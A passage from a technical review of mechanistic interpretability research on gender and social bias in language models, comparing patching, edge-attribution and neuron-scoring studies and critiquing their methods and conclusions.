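| 0 to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| −6 to 2 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 3.51 |
| 0 to 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |

In the first row, the change is small and starts where the curve is nearly straight, so the estimate is almost exact. In the second row, the curve is saturated at the start, so a small step changes almost nothing and the estimate misses 98% of a large effect. In the third row, the curve flattens partway through the change, so the estimate is four times too high.

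Attention weights can saturate in this way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that if a head gives a word a weight of 0.001, the underlying score has to rise by about ln(1/0.001), or 6.9, before the weight becomes large. The gradient at the starting point barely reflects this later rise. To address this, *AtP* (2024) presents an improved version of the method that recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the later steps. It also addresses a second kind of miss, where a part has large positive and negative effects that cancel out in the estimate.

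The estimates can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections between parts of a model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as the true effects. These results are a reason to treat the scores as a rough ranking.

More recent work tries to detect and correct these errors. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how the layers after the patched part respond. They compute the next term of the approximation, which measures the curvature of that response, and flag an estimate as unreliable when this term is large compared with the estimate. In the second row of the toy example, the term is 0.31, four times the estimate of 0.08. Adding it gives only 0.39, still far from the true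 value of 3.51, but splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 3.68. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step correction removed up to 82% of the error. It may not be necessary to correct every component, since four accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 test in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

Prakash and Lee worked before these corrections existed, but they used attribution patching more or less as Nanda recommends. They applied it to head outputs, where it tends to be most accurate, and followed it with real patches. Real patches reveal heads whose attribution scores were too high, but they cannot recover an important head that was left off the shortlist.

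### Copying to the last position

To see roughly when the preference appears at the last position, Prakash and Lee used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the vector at that position after an intermediate layer and scores words with it, as though that layer were the last:

score of a word after layer k = stored vector for the word · rescaled vector after layer k

By layer 20 in LLaMA-3-8B, and layer 22 in the other two models, more than 70% of prompts had the stereotypical order. This is weaker evidence than it seems because male-stereotyped occupations make up 73% of the list, so a layer where "he" always outscored "she" would pass the 70% mark even if it carried no information about the occupation.

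Prakash and Lee next used attribution patching to select between 10 and 100 heads at the positions after the occupation word. Patching these heads did not reverse the pronoun order in any of the three models. Most heads within a layer had similar attribution scores, so they concluded that the heads of a layer share the copying. They then patched the full attention output of every layer up to layer 20 that contained a selected head, an average of 15 layers in LLaMA-3-8B and 18 in the other two. When the layers were selected using the top 90 heads, this reversed the order in 80% of prompts for LLaMA-3-8B, about 70% for LLaMA-2-7B and fewer than 50% for Mistral-7B. Going up to layer 25 raised the figures to 85% for LLaMA-2-7B and 83% for Mistral-7B, and including all layers reversed the remaining cases.

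That last result follows from the architecture, because the occupation can affect the last position only through attention. Patching 15 to 18 of the first 20 or so layers replaces almost everything that attention delivers, so a high success rate is weak evidence about which heads do the copying. The experiment is more informative about which layers the copying happens in. In LLaMA-3-8B, most prompts needed no patch above layer 20, while Mistral-7B often needed patches from the next few layers as well.

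It is harder to explain why patching 100 heads reversed nothing. Those heads are only a tenth of the total, whereas 15 full layers contain 480. The ranking may have missed important heads or included many that carry the same information, as probably happened when Yan and colleagues ranked GPT-2's neurons one by one. Other heads may also have compensated for the patched ones, a possibility that Prakash and Lee list as a limitation.

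The patch may have partly worked without anyone noticing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures exaggerate changes near the threshold and miss large changes that don't cross it. Here, a patch that moves the logit difference from −2 to −0.1 counts as a failure, and one that moves it from −0.05 to 0.05 counts as a success. With the raw logit differences, readers could have told whether patching 100 heads had no effect or fell just short of the threshold.

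### Late MLPs

The third stage takes place at the last position, after the information has arrived. Prakash and Lee expected MLPs in the lower and middle layers to turn this information into a pronoun preference, and later MLPs to amplify it. They tested the later MLPs by patching all of them from layer 21 up at the last position. The order stayed the same in 93% of prompts for LLaMA-3-8B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 100% for LLaMA-2-7B.

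So the late MLPs rarely determine which pronoun ranks first, but a count of reversals can't show whether they amplify the preference. Suppose "he" leads by 2 logits after layer 20 and the late MLPs add another 1.5. If the patch changes their contribution to −1.5, the lead drops from 3.5 to 0.5, but "he" still ranks first, so the experiment registers no effect.

The few reversals mostly involved male-stereotyped occupations in "The [profession] cried because" and female-stereotyped ones in "The [profession] yelled because". Prakash and Lee suggest that the late MLPs associate verbs with gender. But the verb is the same in both runs, so the patch does not change it. A simpler explanation is that the verb and the occupation already favour different pronouns in these prompts. If "cried" favours "she" and "wrestler" favours "he", the two pronouns may be almost equally likely before the patch,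 and then a small change is enough to cause a reversal.

### Washing the dishes

Prakash and Lee also tried the approach on a stereotype that doesn't involve an occupation. LLaMA-3-8B tends to complete "Washing the dishes is the duty of the" with words such as "wife" or "women". They propose a chain from "dishes" to two features, "household" and "woman", which combine with the grammar of the sentence to produce "wife".

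To find the source of "household", they replaced "dishes" with "road", for which the model predicts words like "people" and "municipality". They copied the output of a single MLP, in layer 1, from "road" to "dishes". The top predictions changed from "wife", "kitchen" and "maid" to "residents", "municipality" and "government". To find the source of "woman", they replaced "dishes" with "car", which makes "man" a likely completion. After the same patch, the model predicted "owner", "car", "driver" and "man", and the probability of "woman" fell sharply. They concluded that the layer 1 MLP derives both features.

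A third comparison, on grammar, removed the final "the" from the prompt. "Woman" and "women" remained likely, but "wife" became much less so. Copying the MLP outputs of layers 4 to 15 from the last position of the full prompt brought "wife" back into the top ten. This is the paper's most direct evidence that MLPs in the lower and middle layers shape the answer at the last position, though it comes from one sentence. Patching a set of copying heads, chosen from the layers up to 20, also reversed the model's preference.

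The road and car patches show that the layer 1 MLP strongly influences which object the model represents, but not that it produces a "woman" feature. "Owner" and "driver" are what one would expect if the patch had simply turned the dishes into a car. The model could then associate cars with men anywhere between layer 2 and the output. Evidence for two separate features would require a patch that removes "woman" and leaves "household" in place, but both patches replaced the MLP's entire output for the word.

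### A changed gender or a changed occupation

Copying the "nanny" outputs into a prompt about a doctor might change only the doctor's gender, or it might turn the doctor into something like a nanny. To find out which, Prakash and Lee had the models continue the text after patching. For each model, they took 20 prompts where the order had reversed and checked whether the text was still clearly about the original occupation.

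| Model | Occupation kept after MLP patch | Pronoun switched after MLP patch | Occupation kept after attention patch | Pronoun switched after attention patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 75% | 80% | 25% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Prakash and Lee say that the occupation is retained in most cases, but for LLaMA-3-8B after the MLP patch, they report that it is retained in 8 of 20 texts. Some of the other 12 may have been too vague or garbled to classify, so the patch did not necessarily erase the occupation in all of them.

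Even texts that count as retaining the occupation can be ambiguous. One patched continuation reads "The architect yelled that she is a thief", which repeats the word without showing that the model still treats her as an architect. The starting vector for "architect" remains in the residual stream, and later positions can copy the word from there. In another text, generated after attention patching, a cosmetologist is a former member of the Russian army, so the patch seems to have brought in more than gender.

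Prakash and Lee inferred the "male" feature from the change of pronoun and did not observe it directly. A model without any such feature could produce the same results. If attention moved only the occupation and a late MLP turned it into "he", patching either the early MLPs at "doctor" or the attention layers would still reverse the pronoun. Deciding between the two accounts requires finding out whether the information already represents gender when it leaves the occupation word.

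### Fine-tuning each stage

Prakash and Lee also tested whether retraining one stage removes the stereotype. They trained the models on 18,380 sentences with swapped gender words, such as "She had no passion about anything", where the original had "He". In one variant they updated only the early MLPs, and in the other they updated only the attention heads they had identified as copying heads. They then measured bias on their occupation prompts and on two benchmarks from the GPT-2 studies, Winobias and CrowS-Pairs.

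| Model | Occupation prompts | Winobias | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, original | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| early MLPs retrained | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| attention retrained | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, original | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| early MLPs retrained | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| attention retrained | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| early MLPs retrained | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
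| attention retrained | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Prakash and Lee define the score as the share of cases where a model prefers the anti-stereotypical sentence. Under that definition, the scores would mean that the original models almost always choose "she" for a doctor, which contradicts the rest of the study. The scores make sense only as the share of stereotypical choices, with 0.50 as the neutral value.

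On this reading, retraining the early MLPs worked for Mistral-7B but hardly changed LLaMA-3-8B's occupation score, even though patching those MLPs had reversed the pronoun about equally often in both models. Components where patching has a large effect are therefore not always good ones to retrain.

The attention variant was also less targeted than it sounds. Prakash and Lee say they selected 100 heads, which contain at most about 210 million parameters, but they list 964 million trained parameters for LLaMA-3-8B. That is exactly the size of 23 of the model's 32 attention layers.

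They conclude that such interventions can reduce bias without harming the model's overall performance, but their scores measure only bias. Interventions in early layers can harm performance. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) switched off just two neurons in layer 2 of the original Llama-7B. Its accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic.

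### Looking for the gender feature directly

Yu and Ananiadou also came closer to observing the missing feature. They compared Llama-7B's activations on "The nurse is a", where it ranks "woman" above "man", and "The guard is a", where it ranks "man" higher. To interpret a neuron, they compared the vector it writes into the residual stream with the stored word vectors, much as the logit lens does with the whole stream. One neuron in layer 11 favours "herself", "woman" and "actress" when its activation is positive, and "himself" and "male" when it is negative. Its activation was 0.15 for the nurse and −0.04 for the guard. A neuron in layer 14 with the opposite orientation had activations of −0.06 for the nurse and 0.18 for the guard.

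According to Yu and Ananiadou, these neurons act at the occupation word, and a head in layer 18 then moves the information to the last position, where it activates more gender neurons, including one in layer 20. When they switched heads off one at a time over 2,000 sentences, switching off this head reduced the model's gender bias the most. This supports the view that attention moves gender and not just the occupation. It also suggests a different reading of the MLP patches in layers 1 to 5. Those layers might establish the kind of occupation, and layers 11 to 14 might derive the gender from it. A patch in the early layers would reverse the pronoun under either reading.

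The neuron-level account rests on two sentences, and neither "woman" (ranked 15th) nor "man" (109th) was a likely completion for the nurse. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) provides evidence on a larger scale. It measured how masculine or feminine first names are in the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B. When the model had to guess occupations from biographies, it was more accurate for pastors with masculine names and less accurate for dietitians with masculine names. These differences correlated with the internal measure of a name's gender, which makes a gender feature plausible but does not establish that the model uses it.

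The most detailed trace so far concerns a word that specifies gender outright. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer model into thousands of simple pieces and traced how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". One piece of the first layer's MLP is active on female names and on text about women. It feeds a piece of the last layer's attention, which carries the information from "princess" to "lost". When they removed the attention piece, the top prediction became "his".

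Bushnaq and colleagues found no equally specific "male" route for "The prince lost". The corresponding pieces responded to both genders, though more often to male contexts, and when only those pieces were active, the model predicted "his" even for the princess. The researchers suggest that the model predicts "his" by default and "her" only when there is active evidence for it. If larger models work the same way, describing a chain from "doctor" to "male" to "he" may be misleading, since the model could be predicting "he" simply because nothing indicates a woman.

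Their results also show that finding a few sufficient parts means little. With six parts active and the rest switched off, the probability of "her" rose from 0.586 to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 when they left some of the other parts partly active, chosen to lower it as much as possible. Under the same test, the probability with a set of 150 parts was much higher, at 0.443.

### The pathway in newer models

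Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied a harder task. The text states a technician's pronoun and may then mention a customer with a different pronoun, after which the model must supply the technician's pronoun again. The model can go by the stated pronoun, the most recent one or the stereotype. They trained an algorithm to find a few directions in the residual stream that change the answer as expected if the model were following one of these cues. This is closer than patching whole outputs to changing "male" without changing "technician". In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for the stereotype worked best at layer 8 of 32, with a success rate of 74%. This fits an early origin for the bias, although the layers they list for the other models are inconsistent.

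Training rewards any direction that changes the output, so part of a learned direction's measured effect may come from a route that the model does not normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that such a direction can raise a tiny attention weight to a large value, which copying the complete vector does not do.

Trinley and colleagues found that models differ widely in how much copying depends on a few heads. Switching off 11 heads lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-1B from 94% to 16%, and switching off 29 lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B from 88% to 30%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the 11 selected heads lowered accuracy only from 100% to 96%, no more than removing 11 random ones. Prakash and Lee's selected heads also failed in LLaMA-3-8B. Together, these results suggest that copying in this family involves many heads. The comparison is indirect, because Trinley and colleagues studied heads that copy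 a pronoun stated in the text. They argue that stereotypes take the same route as stated pronouns, because the directions for the two overlap.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* identified gender neurons in the early layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each sentence in the larger of its two datasets contained an explicit gender term and a matching pronoun, so these neurons may respond to words like "actress" and "her" rather than to stereotypes about occupations. They therefore may not add support for an early origin of bias.

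Late layers may matter more than the patches from layer 21 upwards suggest. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) measured female association at each layer of four models that process images as well as text. For nurses and makeup artists, the association peaked about three quarters of the way through the network and was still clearly female at the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it built up through the middle layers and then collapsed just before the output, in several cases becoming male. These measurements didn't involve patching, so they don't show which parts of the network cause the collapse. But if similar reversals occur in text models, an intervention that removes the stereotype at the occupation word could leave a separate preference for "he" near the output.

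## Searching a whole model for biased neurons and connections

Prakash and Lee tested a proposed path one stage at a time, so they could not show that attention carries the output of the early MLPs. Other researchers have used an algorithm to score every head, neuron or connection in a model, without proposing a path first.

Searching the whole model can turn up parts that nobody would have thought to test. But some parts will rank highest even if none of them matters much, so researchers need to intervene on the selected parts and measure the output. They also need to do the same to an equal number of random parts, because damaging enough of any model will change its answers.

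### Patching a single connection

When a researcher patches one part of a model, the change reaches every later part that uses its output. Suppose patching an early MLP at "nurse" shifts the logit difference by 1.5, and patching a late attention head shifts it by 1.2. These two numbers could be the same whether the head gets its information from the MLP or the two work separately.

Edge patching tests the link itself. An edge is the connection from one part's output to one later part's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change one term of it for a single reader. Let x be what the head reads at "nurse" in the ordinary run, a the MLP's contribution to x, and a′ the MLP's contribution in the "man" run. The head then receives

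x − a + a′

while every other part still reads x. If the logit difference shifts by 1.1, most of the MLP's effect can travel through this head. If it doesn't move, the effect probably takes another route. Tracing a path across several layers means testing each link in this way.

A model has far more edges than parts. An attention head reads the residual stream three times, to compute the queries and keys that determine where it attends and the values that hold the content it copies. If these count as separate inputs, GPT2-small has 32,491 edges between its starting vectors, 144 heads, 12 MLPs and output. Automated circuit discovery patches the edges one at a time and leaves an edge patched if the output hardly changes. The unpatched edges form the circuit. If two edges carry the same information, the search may discard the first one it tests and keep the other, so a circuit found this way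 may not be the only one that works.

A faster option is to apply attribution patching to edges:

estimated effect of the edge = (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂x

Here ∂y/∂x is the gradient of the output measure y with respect to the head's input. As with single parts, the scores give only a rough ranking.

### Three searches of the same 144 heads

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) compared three search methods on GPT2-small. It used the templates from Vig and colleagues with a longer list of 299 occupations, and patched only at the last position. The first method was ordinary mediation analysis, which ranked the heads by their individual indirect effects and kept the top ten. The second was automated circuit discovery.

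The third method learned a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each head. A value of 0 leaves the head's output alone and a value of 1 replaces it with the output from the counterfactual prompt. Training adjusts all the numbers together to change the pronoun as much as possible, with penalties for using many heads and for disturbing the model's other predictions. Unlike ranking heads by their separate effects, this method can account for heads that duplicate each other.

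Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods. Three random sets of ten would have almost none in common, so the agreement isn't luck. But all three methods used the same prompts and counterfactuals, and Chintam and colleagues suspect that the data influenced which heads the methods identified. That could explain why the heads in their study were in later layers than the ones Vig and colleagues found with Winobias.

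They then retrained only the selected heads on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. As a control, they retrained ten random heads that none of the methods had picked. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, so a negative number means the retrained model did worse. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and BLiMP tests its grammar.

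| Parts retrained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Occupation prompts | Perplexity | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | +3.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 | −16.6 | −3.0 |
| Ten heads from the learned mask | +4.8 | +0.9 | +2.9 | −17.5 | −2.4 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | +1.9 | +1.3 | −17.0 | −3.0 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.2 | −12.6 | −3.4 |
| Whole model | −1.4 | +4.6 | +2.3 | −44.2 | −3.9 |

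The selected heads did better than the random control heads on CrowS-Pairs, where the learned mask lowered the share of stereotypical choices from 0.58 to 0.55. They did only slightly better on the occupation prompts, which had been used in the search, and worse on Winobias.

Chintam and colleagues emphasise that retraining a few heads harms the model much less than retraining all of it. That is true, but the random heads were just as cheap. The saving comes from training few parts and not from finding the right ones. (The study also lists identical results on all seven of its measures for the heads from mediation analysis and those from circuit discovery. Judging by the overlaps it reports, the two sets differ by at least one head, so this is probably a copying error.)

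### Connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, searched for edges in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. They studied nationality bias with prompts such as "Afghan people are so", which a model might complete with "poor", and occupational bias with prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded".

To score an edge, they replaced the nationality in the prompt with "Emirati" and the occupation with "broadcaster", because the models showed little or no bias for these words. They then used edge attribution patching to estimate how much the output would change, in either direction, if the edge carried its value from the altered prompt. They measured the output as the total probability of positive words, or of male words, among the ten most likely next words.

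That measure doesn't isolate bias. An edge that makes the model less likely to produce any adjective would get a high score for lowering the probability of positive words, even if it didn't affect the balance between positive and negative ones. Chandna and colleagues also tried the difference between the two probabilities, which is closer to a measure of bias, but they preferred the one-sided version because the selected edges reproduced the full model's value more closely. For nationality, a separate sentiment classifier labeled words as positive or not based on the completed sentence, including the nationality, so the classifier's own associations may have affected the labels.

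The highest-scoring edges were mostly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 Large, and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama 2. Chandna and colleagues conclude that only certain layers encode bias. This describes GPT-2 Large well, since the list includes only five of its 36 layers, but it fits Llama 2 less well, since the list includes 14 layers, nearly half of the 32 in its smallest version.

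The second argument for localisation is weaker. Removing the top 40% of edges lowered the measure by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, while the same reduction in GPT-2 Large required removing 60%. If these are percentages of all edges, 40% of GPT-2 Small is about 13,000 connections, which is too many to call "a few edges". They could be percentages of a smaller set of top edges, but that is hard to reconcile with the next experiment, where 400 edges had a much smaller effect.

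In that experiment, Chandna and colleagues replaced the values on the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, the top 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and the top 3,000 in Llama 2. This intervention actually changes the models' output. They also tested the altered models on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The results are percentage changes.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Small, bias | GPT-2 Small, CoLA | GPT-2 Large, bias | GPT-2 Large, CoLA | Llama 2, bias | Llama 2, CoLA |
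|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.9 | −22.6 | +8.9 | −3.1 | −9.2 | −2.1 |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.4 | −18.1 | −71.3 | −4.7 | −35.4 | −0.01 |
| "The doctor did a mistake…" | −21.9 | −0.7 | −2.9 | −6.4 | −28.8 | −5.7 |
| "The doctor did a miracle…" | −19.9 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −10.0 | −25.0 | −7.1 |

Bias fell in 11 of the 12 cases, though sometimes only slightly. The exception was GPT-2 Large on the plain nationality prompt, possibly because of how the edges were ranked. The score ignores the sign of an effect, so the top 1,000 edges can include some that were reducing the bias.

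Chandna and colleagues' results don't show a consistent trade-off between reducing bias and keeping other abilities, though they describe the trade-off as fundamental. In Llama 2, replacing the edges for the second nationality prompt cut the bias by 35% and barely lowered scores on CoLA or on a test of finding names in text. In GPT-2 Large, replacing the edges for the "miracle" prompt lowered the CoLA score by 10% and barely affected bias. Some loss of ability is unsurprising whichever edges are replaced, because the method feeds the model information from a different, corrupted sentence. The main results don't include random edges for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the change in bias or ability is specific to the selected edges.

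### Edges that change with the wording

The most useful part of the study is its test of whether the same edges reappear when an incidental detail changes. Adding "As expected" to the nationality prompt hardly alters its meaning, yet the two versions shared few top edges. The top edges largely matched between a prompt about a doctor who makes a mistake and one about a doctor who performs a miracle, even though the meaning differs.

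The form of the sentences may explain this. "As expected" pushes every later word to a new position, while the two doctor prompts have the same grammar and nearly the same words in the same places. If sentence form is the reason, the search is partly picking up how the model handles a particular sentence pattern. Different wording alone might also explain why the edges for nationality and occupation barely overlapped, since the edges for two versions of the nationality prompt barely overlapped either. Chandna and colleagues instead read the small overlap between nationality and occupation as a sign that a model has separate circuits for different biases.

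They also fine-tuned the models on positive statements about every nationality and, separately, on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with the prompts. They report that training on Shakespeare left the models' bias unchanged. The top edges changed noticeably in both cases, so a list of biased edges may go out of date even after training that has no visible effect on the bias.

It is less clear how far the circuit actually moved. When thousands of edges have similar scores, small shifts in those scores can reorder the top of the list while the model works much as before. Scoring the edges twice in the same model, with two different samples of nationalities, would show how much overlap to expect when the model hasn't changed. A more direct test would be to check whether replacing the edges found before fine-tuning still lowers the bias in the fine-tuned model.

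### Scoring neurons by integrated gradients

Searches for neurons face the same saturation problem as attribution patching. Integrated gradients deal with it by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. One raises a neuron from zero to its normal activation in small steps. At each step, one measures how quickly the gap between two answers changes, then averages these rates and multiplies by the activation. With w for the activation, m for the number of steps, and P₁ and P₂ for the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and the alternative:

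score = (w / m) × Σ ∂(P₁ − P₂)/∂w, measured at activations w/m, 2w/m, …, w

The S-shaped curve from the earlier toy example shows the benefit of integrated gradients. Suppose the neuron's normal activation is 8, where the curve is almost flat. The true effect of switching the neuron off is 2.00. The gradient at 8 gives an estimate of 0.01, while integrated gradients with 20 steps give 1.80.

This works because adding up small changes gives the whole change. If nothing else in the formula varies, the score approaches

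(P₁ − P₂ with the neuron on) − (P₁ − P₂ with the neuron at zero)

as the steps get smaller. So although it is calculated from gradients, the score for one neuron estimates a real intervention on the prompts used for the search. It doesn't estimate what happens when one switches off hundreds of neurons together, or what happens on a different task.

The score also isn't an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because it compares the neuron's activation with zero rather than with its value under a counterfactual prompt. A neuron that makes "women" more likely than "men" in every sentence would get a high score wherever "women" is the stereotyped answer, even if it didn't respond to the stereotype.

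### The last two layers of Llama

The November 2026 study *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* applied this method to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. It covered English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and seven kinds of bias, including religion, age and disability. The search prompts came from translations of CrowS-Pairs. For example, the model had to fill the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things", and the score used the gap between "Women" and "Men".

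As a comparison, Gamboa and colleagues selected neurons by when they were active. They calculated how often each neuron's activation was above zero on text with each type of bias and on neutral Wikipedia text, then picked neurons that were active mainly for one type of bias. This second method doesn't use the model's answers, and it could easily pick up differences in style between Wikipedia and CrowS-Pairs.

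They set the selected neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different groups. They used the questions where the text doesn't give enough information, so that "unknown" is the correct answer. The bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share counts only answers that name one of the two people.

| Model | Original bias score | Neurons chosen by activity at zero | Neurons chosen by integrated gradients at zero | Accuracy on general questions, before and after |
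|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

The accuracy figures are for the neurons chosen by integrated gradients. These neurons clearly affect the answers on a different benchmark from the one used to find them, which is stronger evidence than a score alone.

Llama's bias score fell sharply, but the model also lost ten percentage points on general questions. Damage to the model could explain part of the fall in bias, because a model that picked among the three BBQ answers at random would name the two people equally often and get a bias score of zero. The neurons chosen by activity are a useful comparison, but the main results don't include random neurons. Olmo's result is more convincing because its bias score fell by a quarter while its accuracy fell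 by only 1.5 points.

Most of the neurons the search found in Llama were in layers 31 and 32, the last two. Neurons there have almost no later layers to act through, so they mostly affect the next word directly. In these prompts the next word is the name of a group, which makes it hard to tell neurons that carry a stereotype from neurons that help produce words like "women". Disability was an exception, with more of its neurons in layers 1, 2, 7, 8 and 11.

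Gamboa and colleagues also took the top 500 neurons for each language and each type of bias and counted how many each pair shared. Pairs of languages shared 6.6% to 30.6% of their top neurons, and pairs of biases shared 11.4% to 80.8%. These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share well under 1%, and even the lowest overlap is far above that. Gamboa and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the languages use largely distinct neurons. Filipino had some of the lowest overlaps, which they attribute to how little Filipino text was in the models' training data. The Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexuality, though, so part of the difference may come from the topics.

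Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller count in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*. They turned 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs into fill-in-the-blank prompts for four versions of BERT, with ten wordings for each stereotype. Using integrated gradients, they identified an average of one to three neurons per stereotype. That number depends on the score threshold for counting a neuron, so it doesn't measure how many neurons contribute.

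When Voria and colleagues switched off the neurons for a whole category of bias, typically 13 to 18 of them, the models became less confident in the stereotyped answer, and perplexity rose by 71% to 134%. To check whether the effect was specific to that category, they also tested prompts about other categories. Perplexity rose by 30% to 42% in three of the models but by 103% in the fourth. This control tests whether the neurons matter more for one category than for others, but not whether switching off random neurons would have a similar effect. Higher perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean less bias, since the probability could move to an irrelevant word instead of to another group.

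### Neurons that differ but don't matter

A neuron can respond very differently to stereotyped text and still have no influence on what the model writes. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, provides a good example from GPT-2 Small. The material was StereoSet, which has sentences with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated ending, such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty", "clean" or "paper". The score for each neuron was

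score = ½ × (activation for stereotype / activation for anti-stereotype) + ½ × (activation for stereotype / activation for unrelated word)

Of the 200 highest-scoring attention features, 30 were in layer 0, the most of any layer. Of the top 200 MLP features, 33 were in layer 4. An even spread would put about 17 in each layer, so these peaks are moderate.

The score is unstable because it divides one activation by another, and the divisor can be very close to zero. For example, an activation of 0.5 for the stereotype and 0.000001 for the anti-stereotype gives a ratio of 500,000. The highest score in the study, 707,766, may be due more to a tiny denominator than to a specialised neuron.

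D'Souza then switched off the top 100 features of each type, one at a time. The average effect on the likelihood of the stereotyped ending was between 0.01% and 0.03%. Between 41% and 51% of the changes made the stereotype more likely, roughly what one would expect if the features were unrelated to the stereotype. The layer peaks are therefore weak evidence of where bias arises.

In a second experiment, a probe classifier could tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences with 73% accuracy from the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, and with 80% accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza ranked the neurons by how much each contributed to the classifier, and found that removing about 5% of them reduced its accuracy to chance. This experiment had a baseline of randomly removed neurons.

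But zeroing the highest-ranked neurons in the models themselves barely reduced their preference for stereotypes. The share of cases where the model preferred the stereotype fell from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 Small and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama. This test had no random baseline, though one would hardly matter with changes this small.

D'Souza suggests that the stereotype is spread redundantly across the model, so that other parts make up for the ones removed. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the probe was never detecting a stereotype. A classifier trained only on GPT-2's starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, did just as well, with 73.4% accuracy. These vectors represent each word separately, so the probe might have learned that words like "dirty" tend to appear in the stereotyped sentences.

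### Whether a neuron is a sensible unit

These searches assume that a single neuron has a meaningful role. For several years, many researchers doubted this because the same neuron often responds to unrelated texts, so they studied features learned by a separate network instead. Several studies from 2026 have reopened the question. The first, in January, was *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with learned features.

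In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

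So it seems reasonable to label individual neurons, but a single neuron is less likely to hold a whole stereotype. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. If stereotypes work like facts, switching off neurons one at a time will make each one look unimportant, and a list of one to three neurons per stereotype is probably incomplete.

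Other estimates also point to large numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in one large model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% can still be many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models with the same limit on the error and counted the neurons that had to stay on for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, even as the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. A stereotype might need far fewer, since these counts cover everything a model does with a token, but there is no reason to expect the list of neurons to stay short as models grow.

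This work concerns the units inside an MLP, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. None of it was about social bias, and it applies more directly to some of the searches than to others. Gamboa and colleagues and Voria and colleagues searched among these units, but Vig and colleagues and D'Souza also used "neuron" to mean a single entry of a layer's output vector. Many units write to each entry, so the new evidence gives no reason to think that an entry has its own meaning.

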